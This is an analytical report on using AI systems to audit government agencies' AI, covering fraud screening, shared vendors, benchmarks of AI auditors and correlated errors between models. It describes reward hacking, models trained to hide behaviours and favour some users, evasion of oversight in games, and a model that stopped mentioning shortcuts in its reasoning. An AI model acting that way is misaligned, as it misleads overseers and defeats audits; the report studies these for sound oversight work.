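PRAC based its largest fraud estimate on a random sample of 662,000 identity records from 67.5 million funded applications, or about 1%, according to MeriTalk. Analysts asked the Social Security Administration (SSA) three yes-or-no questions about each record, including whether the person was alive. From the answers, Dieffenbach (2026) estimates about $79 billion in potentially fraudulent payments, involving over 1.4 million Social Security numbers that were invalid or possibly stolen.

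SSA answered within days and did not have to hand over its records. This approach avoids a dispute about access, but it depends on the agency answering honestly. It worked here because the money came from other programmes, so SSA had little reason to hide anything.

The Treasury screened about $3.7 trillion in payments in fiscal year 2026, according to PRAC's *Press Releases*. But the Treasury is an agency checking the government's own payments, so this screening does not add to independent oversight.

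Automated coverage also predates current AI. Brazil's federal auditors have for years used a system called ALICE to scan public tenders for warning signs, so they can question a purchase before the government spends the money. In Brazil's lottery experiment, the threat of an audit reduced corruption in purchasing. As with PRAC's tools, a person has to decide whether to investigate a warning.

PRAC's tools and the Treasury's screening search for payments to the wrong people. Scans of payments can't find claimants whom an agency wrongly turned down, because those claimants were never paid. Fraud tools can also produce false accusations, as MiDAS did. An OIG that used AI only to search for fraud could recover a lot of money and still learn almost nothing about whether the agency's own model treated people correctly.

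### The same product on both sides

Veterans Affairs is the clearest case of an agency and its overseer using the same AI product. VA provides Copilot Chat to all its staff, and the OIG's inspectors used it to review evidence for a report about the risks of Copilot Chat. The OIG names the product but not the model behind it, so an outsider can't tell whether inspectors and clinicians used the same version. Copilot Chat had no web search during the review, but VA had enabled web search by the time the OIG published the report.

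The OIG may also depend on the department for file storage, as well as for a chat tool. Footnotes in its report show that its inspection files and the web pages of VA's AI team are on the same domain in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing files. This doesn't mean that VA officials can open the OIG's files, but it raises the questions of who administers the system, who can see what inspectors type into Copilot Chat, and who could switch it off.

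The Small Business Administration (SBA) and its inspector general seem to use different software. The SBA has Palantir's tools, while its inspector general chairs the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, which has its own. But both sets of tools analyse pandemic loan data, so gaps in those data could mislead both the agency and its inspector general. The SBA also says it is working with its inspector general's office on pandemic fraud, so that office might pursue leads from the same Palantir software it needs to audit.

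An OIG could end up with the same AI supplier as its agency without anyone choosing it. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) distinguishes agencies that sought out AI through new contracts from cases in which industry introduced it. An office that shares its department's software may receive the same AI in an update. An inspector general who wants a different supplier first needs to know whose AI the agency uses. About 80% of the IRS's AI uses involved contractors, but as of May 2025 the agency had not searched its existing contracts for AI. A shared supplier matters more if its models make the same mistakes in the agency's work and in the audit of that work.

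### Oversight that stops at approval

AI agents make oversight harder because they can work across several departments and databases. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) asked whether government offices are ready to oversee them. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed six German officials (three from federal agencies, two from state agencies and one from a city). All six had taken a course Schmitz coordinated on AI in the public sector.

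The officials described oversight that mostly happens before a system goes into use. Separate units for matters such as data protection and cybersecurity can veto a project. Project teams consult these units about changes, such as adding a feature or processing a new kind of data, but the units generally do not monitor a system after approving it. Relations can be adversarial, and some teams reduce a project's scope before the units see it. Only one official mentioned an AI oversight body with formal authority.

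Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents will strain this arrangement because they produce far too many events to refer each one to a separate office. They propose giving much of the responsibility to the departments that use the agents, with some central coordination. They also advise designers not to assume they can see every step an agent takes, since government work often passes through old computer systems and partly manual processes. These gaps would also be a problem for an AI auditor that relies on complete activity logs.

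Six people from one course can't represent the German government, let alone the American one. They described how their offices oversee existing digital projects, so the conclusions about agents are predictions. The IRS offers a partial test because it suspended central reviews in March 2025 and left oversight to the units that used each system, though without the central coordination that Schmitz and colleagues recommend. GAO concluded that this made oversight more fragmented. A department that supervises its own agents is not independent, so an inspector general would still have to test whether its supervision works.

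### How much AI auditing of AI exists

None of the tools these overseers have described checks the decisions of an agency's model. GAO studied the IRS's AI by analysing inventories, reading documents and interviewing officials. The VA OIG used AI to read evidence about AI, but its inspectors did not run test cases to measure the chat tools' errors. They cited Asgari and colleagues instead.

The closest equivalents to AI auditors are inside the agencies. Two IRS systems monitor what users do on the agency's computers and flag suspicious behaviour for officials to review. An AI auditor that read an agent's activity log would do a similar job, though software trained to spot suspicious employees might not detect a misbehaving agent. The IRS also has contract management software with an AI search function, and GAO suggested using it to look for AI that the agency did not know it had bought. The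 search would help an auditor decide what to audit, but it would not test the systems it found.

There is no public sign that a federal inspector general or GAO routinely uses one AI system to audit another, though some of this work may be secret. The IRS withheld 65 of its 126 AI uses from public reporting because they were sensitive or were exempt research projects, and an OIG could have good reasons not to reveal how it tests an agency's model. Government experience therefore can't yet provide a detection rate or a false alarm rate for an AI auditor.

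## Tests of AI systems as auditors

AI auditors' detection rates have varied widely in experiments. One auditor caught 86% of the faults planted in a simulated refund desk and raised no false alarms. Another, which had to find what was wrong with a whole model without knowing what to look for, succeeded in about 36% of its attempts. Most of the experiments used small or older models. Newer models should be better auditors, but agencies will buy newer models too, and the mistakes of better models are harder to find.

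### Checking single decisions

Caputo's case for AI auditing is strongest for routine decisions on claims and permits, but few tests have used real claim or permit files. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of how academic disciplines use language models, cites a government payroll audit in which ChatGPT compared accounting records with the regulations. ChatGPT was 96% accurate and cut verification time by 83%. The accuracy figure alone doesn't show whether ChatGPT could detect violations, because if 4% of the records broke the rules, an auditor that passed every record would also be 96% accurate.

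*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system that checks explanations of benefit decisions against the eligibility rules for CalFresh, California's version of the federal food assistance programme. Counties must send CalFresh applicants a notice giving the legal basis for each decision. To build the system, the researchers took appeal rulings from a public state database and extracted the county's explanation, its decision and the facts that the claimant presented. Appeals make good test material because they contain facts that a notice may leave out. But people who appeal aren't typical of everyone who loses benefits, and checking a notice can show only whether the stated reason is lawful, not whether it is the real one.

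Other tests use company accounts. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) inserted errors into data built from real financial tables and scored models separately on noticing that something was wrong, finding the error, resolving it, citing the relevant accounting standard and revising the table. An OIG would want the same breakdown, because a person still has to do most of the work when a model flags a problem without identifying the broken rule.

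*AuditFraudBench* (2026) uses real company filings and fraud cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It leaves out much of what auditors do, such as asking for more evidence and revising their judgement in response. An auditor reviewing Michigan's fraud findings would have needed to do both.

An earlier study with the accounting firm PwC Germany, *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (2025), concluded that off-the-shelf models could not yet reliably assess legal compliance. One of the best models it tested was Llama 2, which is now so old that the result is a poor guide to current models.

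In a larger experiment, *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then check samples of one another's answers. The harder the question, the more often the checkers rejected a correct answer. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they caught a wrong one. If the same is true of benefit claims, false alarms will be most common in complicated cases, which also take staff the longest to sort out.

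OIGs are better placed than most researchers to compare AI auditors realistically, because they have files that human auditors have already examined. The human auditors will have missed some faults, so a person should review any case where an AI auditor's finding differs from the original one.

### Reading an agent's activity records

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) presents the test that most resembles agency work. A simulated agent handles refunds at a customer-support desk under a written procedure. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item and confirm eligibility. It must then either refund exactly the authorised amount or pass the case to a person, and reply to the customer.

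Mohammadi compared 100 correct runs with 300 faulty ones, each made by changing a single step of a correct run. In some of them the agent paid the refund without checking eligibility, which the simulated payment system allowed. Several auditors then tried to tell the faulty runs from the correct ones. The table gives the size of each AI auditor in parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training:

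| Auditor | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules, no AI | 67% | 0% |
| 14-billion-parameter model that sees only the request and final reply | 61% | 33% |
| Same model, sees every step and checks each one | 86% | 0% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, sees every step and checks each one | 99% | 100% |

The smallest model had the highest detection rate but is useless because it flagged everything. The detection rate of the model that saw only the final reply is also misleading, though less obviously. Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged, so this model could not have detected them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type, and it flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often.

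Across all faults, the AI auditor was only 16 percentage points more likely to flag a faulty run than the matching correct one. An OIG that plants faulty claims to test its auditor should therefore also submit the sound version of each claim. Otherwise, the OIG could credit the auditor with detecting faults in claims it would have flagged anyway.

The auditor's performance depended on its instructions as well as its access. Mohammadi showed the larger model every step and tested it on four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. The gap between faulty and correct runs was 69 points when the model was asked only whether the reply was right, and 100 points when it was told to check each step.

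Of the 43 misses by the best auditor in the table, 41 were replies in which the agent made the customer a promise it had no basis for. The fixed rules also missed all 41, because they did not cover the text of the reply. A similar error at a government agency might be a letter that gives a claimant the wrong deadline for an appeal.

The rules otherwise did well for something so cheap, but they were hard to extend. Mohammadi added a rule about the order of the steps. It caught every case in which the agent had skipped reading the policy, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real AI agent that the original rules had passed.

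These results are for planted faults, and a real agent makes a different mix of mistakes. A hundred correct runs are also too few to establish a false alarm rate. Zero false alarms in 100 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6%, or about 36,000 false alarms in a million decisions.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors on a much larger and more varied collection of records. The auditors looked for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task. For example, a programming agent might replace the test of its work with one that always passes. In an agency, a model that managers judge by the size of the backlog might close difficult claims as abandoned.

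Six inexpensive models classified up to 5,021 records as cheating or honest work. The two best were right about 93% of the time and wrongly flagged 2.2% and 3.5% of the honest records. The worst was right 75% of the time and wrongly flagged 35%. An OIG that chose an auditor by price alone could get an accurate model or an inaccurate one.

Four of the models did worse on the records that most resemble an agency's logs, which came from two collections in which agents used tools over many steps. Their accuracy was 11 to 16 percentage points lower than on the other sources, and their detection rates were 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues warn that these records also differed in length, subject and the kind of cheating involved, so the number of steps may not be the cause. The same four models almost always recognised an agent that had tampered with the code that graded it, but they were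 right only 54% to 72% of the time when an agent had interfered with its surroundings, such as by changing a time limit. There were at most 43 examples of this second kind.

*EvilGenie* (2025) also found AI judges "highly effective" at spotting cheating in programming tasks. People reviewed every problem flagged by any detection method and assumed the rest involved no cheating. This gives a reliable false alarm rate but can't reveal cheating that every method missed, just as an OIG that reads only flagged files can't find problems in the files that weren't flagged.

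An agent's account of its own actions can also mislead AI auditors. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) examined mistakes that AI judges made when reviewing records of agents using websites. One judge accepted that an agent had bought the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box, although the agent had not completed a purchase. In another case, the judge repeated the agent's false statement that it had applied a filter.

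*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) is more reassuring. Five models checked 19 compliance items, sometimes with a record of the procedure followed. The record changed how readily some of them flagged an item, but the models still caught nearly every violation. However, they could always see a review that pointed to the problem, so the experiment does not show whether a tidy record would hide a fault that nobody had pointed out.

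### Looking for hidden faults in a model

An auditor that tests a model directly may have no complaint or suspicious file to start from. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an AI investigator works without such leads. The team trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The team also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours.

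The investigator was another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a target at length, made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. It had 16 attempts at each target with each set of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and reports from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that made the target continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |

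The raw-text tool worked because the target had learned to hide its behaviour in conversation but hid it less well elsewhere. The tool helped only when a second AI system wrote the openings. When the investigator had to write them, it did not use the tool in two-thirds of its attempts and did no better than with chat alone.

The Petri reports did some harm. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as those without them, and they often used those questions to pursue suspicions taken from the reports. An OIG that gives one AI auditor's findings to another may narrow the second auditor's search.

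Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools that examine a model's internal calculations, but these did worse than the best tools that only sent it text. An OIG could therefore use the best-performing tools even if its supplier keeps the model's internals secret. The supplier would still have to let the OIG send raw text outside the usual chat format, and the contract should require this.

The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51% for the easiest group of targets and 22% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool raised the rate more than about two percentage points above that of ordinary chat. Repeating an audit would help less than the averages suggest, because some faults are much easier to find than others. With chat alone, the investigator identified an excessive concern for animal welfare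 in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17.

The favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers resembles an abuse that an inspector general might look for, such as a model that delays benefit claims from one city. Ordinary chat with the target model rarely exposed the favouritism. One tool made the target write the user's side of the conversation, and it generated users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the target treated people from different companies, and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The same tool might help expose a biased benefits model, if that model generated claimants from the city whose claims it delays.

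All 56 targets had something to find, so the experiment can't measure the false alarm rate. An investigator could also succeed by submitting nine wrong guesses along with the right one. An office of inspector general could not accuse a vendor based on such a list, but it could test each guess with pairs of artificial claims.

Human teams have also had mixed results auditing AI models. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, and another in which text access alone was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

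Faults that researchers deliberately train into a model may be easier to find than accidental ones. But a benefits model has a much narrower job than a general chatbot, so an investigator would have fewer possibilities to consider.

### When the auditor is weaker than the model

An OIG with a fixed budget may have to audit an agency's newest model with an older or cheaper one. AI researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how fast oversight deteriorates as the capability gap between the two models grows.

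They had language models play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. Each model received two Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess, one for evading oversight and one for providing it. If the evader's score is *D* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D* ÷ 400))

The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and 9% when they differ by 400 points. Engels and colleagues then compared these scores with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. In some games, extra ability helped the overseer more than the evader, and in others it helped the evader more.

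From the fitted lines they projected how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | The overseer's task | Projected success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

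The debate figure is unimpressive because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The projections also include a possible remedy, in which a trusted model vets a slightly stronger one, which then vets an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 80% of the time would all succeed only 51% of the time.

These numbers are too pessimistic for most audits of benefit claims. The evaders were told to deceive, whereas a model that overlooks a surgeon's letter isn't trying to hide anything. In the code game, the closest to an audit, even the strongest evaders did not win significantly more than half their games against the weakest overseers. Stronger evaders won more often because more of their hidden functions worked, not because the functions were harder to spot. The 10% figure is a projection from fitted trends, which may not continue.

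The experiment by Zhou and colleagues is a better guide to ordinary mistakes. As the model answering the questions improved, checkers caught a smaller share of its wrong answers. More capable checkers generally caught more, but extra ability made little difference on easy questions. On the hardest questions, checkers were useless below a certain level of ability.

This could mislead an OIG about an upgrade. Suppose that an agency's new model cuts the share of faulty decisions from 1% to 0.5%, but the AI auditor now catches 60% of the faults instead of 80%. In a million decisions, the auditor would find 3,000 faults instead of 8,000, but it would still miss 2,000, so the upgrade would not help the people whose faulty decisions the audit misses.

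A weaker AI model can audit a stronger one if it has less to judge. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested whether models of four sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, could detect deception by agents of the same four sizes. Ordinary AI judges became less accurate as the agents got larger, and asking the judges to reason step by step did not reliably help. In another setup, the judge only extracted simple facts from the record, and a conventional logic program checked them against the rules. Accuracy then stayed above 90% for every size of agent, and even the smallest judge did well against the largest agent.

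That method should suit income limits and filing deadlines, which an OIG can write as exact rules. It is less promising for deciding whether a surgeon's letter outweighs another doctor's opinion. It also depends on the facts being right, because if the AI part can't read the letter, the logic program will correctly apply the rules to an incomplete file.

Another option is to use an auditor from a different developer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that, on a multiple-choice knowledge test, a checker of the same size from another model family did as well as a much stronger one. On open trivia questions, stronger checkers did better. Using a different family presumably helps because its models make different mistakes, so the benefit will depend on how many mistakes the two developers' models share.

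In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a stronger model performed better after revising its answers in response to a weaker model's criticisms. An agency could use this method to improve decisions before it issues them, but this would not be an audit, because the model under examination would decide which criticisms to accept.

### Whether written reasoning is reliable evidence

Forethought's argument for AI workers relies partly on the reasoning they write down, but an error in training can make that reasoning less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes such an error, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning as well as to its work.

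During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grading process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

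If the 26% rise took shortcuts from 100 to 126, an auditor that read only the reasoning would have seen 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126. It would have reported a 10% fall in shortcuts when the total had risen.

This was a small training run that did not contribute to any released model, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over. Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The same rule would make sense for agencies. If a vendor retrained its model whenever an AI auditor objected to something in the reasoning, the model could learn to leave such things out. The vendor should correct the decision or action instead.

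A model's written reasoning may be incomplete even when it is accurate. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reposts a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. If models do more of their work this way, auditors will have less reasoning to read.

Reading the audited model's reasoning does not help every AI auditor. Quan and colleagues found that removing the reasoning from the records made one small model better at detecting cheating and a larger one slightly worse. An OIG can test its own auditor by running it on the same records with and without the reasoning, which would also show how much the auditor relies on the agency model's stated reasoning.

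Tests of an agency's AI model may not show how it will behave in real use, because some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

### People who check the findings

Most proposals have a person review what the AI auditor flags. But people tend to rely too much on automated advice, and this automation bias can be large even among experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system that were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the scans correctly when the advice was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

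Other studies have found less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. Evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did something close to their real jobs, and these included all four that found no bias. OIG auditors are experts doing their own jobs, but so were the radiologists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the design of the software and whether people are accountable for the result.

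Reviewers may accept a wrong flag, or overlook a fault because the AI auditor did not flag it. They may also stop paying attention after too many false alarms. If only 4% of flags are correct, as in the earlier invented example, a reviewer who dismisses every flag will be right 96% of the time.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews what reduces over-reliance on AI systems. Having people decide before they see the system's answer helps. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they help when checking them is much easier than doing the task from scratch. For example, a reviewer can check the flag "the surgeon's letter on page 14 was never opened" in a minute, but given only "the evidence does not support this denial", the reviewer must trust the auditor or redo the whole case.

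AI systems can also be too trusting. *Trusting the Tool* applies the same ideas to AI systems that use a conventional scanning tool to help find security flaws, and finds that they defer to the tool's evidence unevenly. Replacing the human reviewer with a second AI system might therefore not remove the bias.

*Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots' answers were accurate. An OIG should not rule out AI assistance, but it needs to know what its staff do when the assistance is wrong.

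This matters most for the random sample that an OIG uses to correct its AI auditor's total. The example of a million decisions had 1,000 faults and 19,980 false alarms. If the people reading the sample wrongly agreed with just one false alarm in ten, the corrected total would be about 3,000 faults instead of 1,000. They should therefore read flagged and unflagged files mixed together, and record their own finding on each file before seeing the AI auditor's verdict. The OIG could occasionally show them a deliberately wrong verdict on a file whose correct answer it knows, and count how many of them accept it.

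## Errors that the agency model and its auditor share

An AI auditor won't catch the agency model's error on a claim if the auditor makes the same error. The two systems can share an error without anyone intending it, as when neither can read the surgeon's scanned letter in the back-injury case.

Shared errors have several likely causes. Developers train most large models on much of the same public text, so different models can learn the same mistakes. Models from one developer may also share a base model and similar later training, and nearly all language models use the transformer architecture. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) suggests that shared text, similar training and similar architecture may explain why three companies' models make similar errors, but could not separate their effects.

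The two systems may also depend on the same inputs. If the agency's manual is ambiguous, two unrelated models can misread it in the same way. Experienced examiners may follow conventions that the manual leaves out, such as accepting a form signed by a nurse when the doctor is away. Two models that have only the manual will both reject that form.

### How shared errors reduce detection

Suppose the agency's model gets a share *p*₁ of claims wrong, and an auditor that works through the same claims gets a share *p*₂ wrong. The share that both get wrong is

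*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *r* is the correlation between their errors. It is zero if the two sets of errors are unrelated and rises as they coincide. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to separate the errors that two models would share by chance from the rest. When the only possible decisions are to approve or deny, two wrong answers are the same answer, so the auditor raises no flag.

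If the agency model errs on 5% of claims and the auditor fails on 10%, unrelated errors leave 0.5% of claims wrong and unflagged. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.218 × 0.3, or about 3.3%, for a total of 3.8%. In a million claims, the results would be:

| | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency errors that the auditor flags | 45,000 | 12,300 |
| Agency errors that it misses | 5,000 | 37,700 |
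| Sound decisions that it flags | 95,000 | 62,300 |
| Claims on which the two systems agree | 86% | 93% |

The detection rate drops from 90% to 25%, although the auditor is just as accurate overall. It also raises fewer false alarms and agrees with the agency more often, so an OIG that chose its auditor on either of those measures would pick the one with the lower detection rate.

The correlation in this example can be at most 0.69 rather than 1, because two systems with different error rates can't always fail together. At 0.69, the auditor misses every agency error. The maximum is much lower when agency errors are rare. If the agency model errs on one claim in 1,000, the maximum is less than 0.1, and a correlation of only 0.05 would make the auditor miss 57% of the errors instead of 10%. An OIG therefore can't apply a published study's correlation to its own claims. It needs to know how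 many of the agency model's actual errors its auditor catches.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on thousands of multiple-choice questions. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so choosing among them at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options for most questions, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

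Two models can agree on wrong answers more than chance would predict because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, and people might choose it too. Such agreement is therefore weak evidence that AI models are unusually alike. But when an auditor repeats the agency model's error and approves a wrongful denial, the claimant is harmed whether or not people would have made the same mistake.

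Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after accounting for developer and architecture. On the Stanford leaderboard, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about two percentage points. Brand names can also be a poor guide to how similar two models are. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

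Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, grading the others against its answers. This method overrated models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same provider, because mistakes they shared with the judge were marked correct. It underrated more accurate models, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the judge's answers were wrong. An OIG with a strong auditor could therefore underestimate the error rate of a weaker agency model, while one with an old auditor could get many false alarms about a newer model. Kim and colleagues advise measuring each pair of judge and model against known answers.

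Rating how well résumés fit job descriptions is closer to agency work, such as reviewing claim files, than answering multiple-choice questions is. When 20 models did this, the more accurate ones again differed from human ratings in more similar ways.

### Several auditors instead of one

An OIG could run several auditors and combine their answers, hoping that their mistakes cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula from survey sampling to measure how much this helps. If *k* judges have equally correlated errors, averaging them reduces random variation as much as averaging this number of independent judges:

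*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions about future events. Three auditors whose errors were that correlated would be worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than 1.3 (1 ÷ 0.77).

However, the 0.77 correlation is not good evidence that the three models reason alike. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Any two models' errors on an event include the same outcome, so they would be correlated even if the forecasts were unrelated. If half the events happened and two forecasters independently chose random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86.

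*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) gives a better estimate for recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which response was better in 400 pairs with known answers. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

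Five small, downloadable models had a correlation of only 0.20 with one another, but they were right just 66% of the time. Adding them to six leading models doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet a majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a separate set of safety questions, the mixed group did better than those three, by 71.3% to 68.0%. A weak auditor can be more independent because it makes many mistakes of its own, so independence is worth seeking only if the auditor is also reasonably accurate.

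Kohli tested nine AI judges, mostly older models, on whether one sentence followed from another. Each item had been labelled by 100 people. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and the best single judge did at least as well as the panel. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main set, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46. An OIG that closed a case whenever all its auditors agreed could wrongly close many cases.

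Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be equivalent to four to six independent judges on the same items. The comparison favours people because Kohli treated the human labellers' majority view as the right answer.

### Programs written separately from one specification

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. The method's reliability depends on the versions failing on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

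Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million test cases, and 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the failures had been unrelated, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times.

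About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed so far all involved programs from both universities. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would not have prevented many of these shared failures.

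Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The 1986 paper had warned that the method might be less reliable than theory predicted, and that results from one small program might not apply to others, but it had not rejected the method.

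*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs, written in three programming languages by AI agents using models from several developers. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115 expected if their failures were unrelated. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the agent or the programming language did not get rid of it.

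Ron and colleagues nevertheless make the strongest case for diversity. They formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote within each. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the share with no failures rose from 56% to 68%. Voting protected best against an unusually bad program. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. But a vote can't correct a fault that two of the three programs share.

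Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs written by twelve models for 224 problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when one model had written all three. An OIG should likewise get a better check from a different model than from another copy of the agency's model, but that check would still be far from independent.

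### Buying from another vendor

The easiest remedy to write into a contract is to have the agency and its auditor use different vendors. Veterans Affairs and its OIG both used Copilot Chat. Using different vendors can be worthwhile even if the errors remain partly correlated. In the example of a million claims, reducing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.3 would cut the missed faults from 37,700 to 24,600.

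Studies disagree about how much using an auditor from a different model family would reduce shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to judge labels for online shopping data. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Together, the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, but they still did better than any single judge. Kohli found a much smaller difference, with correlations of 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found practically no difference among leading models.

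Gorbett and colleagues explain why a lower correlation between models may not help much. They had 15 downloadable models judge the same true and false statements. In one comparison, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgements, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered as much as the correlation between the models.

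The same thing could happen to an OIG. With the earlier error rates of 5% and 10%, a correlation of 0.36 leaves 2.9% of claims wrong and unflagged. If the OIG switches to a vendor whose model lowers the correlation to 0.26 but fails on 15% of claims, that share falls only to 2.8%. The OIG would pay for a second procurement and security review and get many more false alarms, with almost no improvement in detection.

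Switching vendors is most likely to help with faults that come from one company's training or software, such as a component that can't open a certain file format. It will do little about errors caused by an ambiguous rule or a document missing from the case file. Both models may also misjudge difficult medical evidence.

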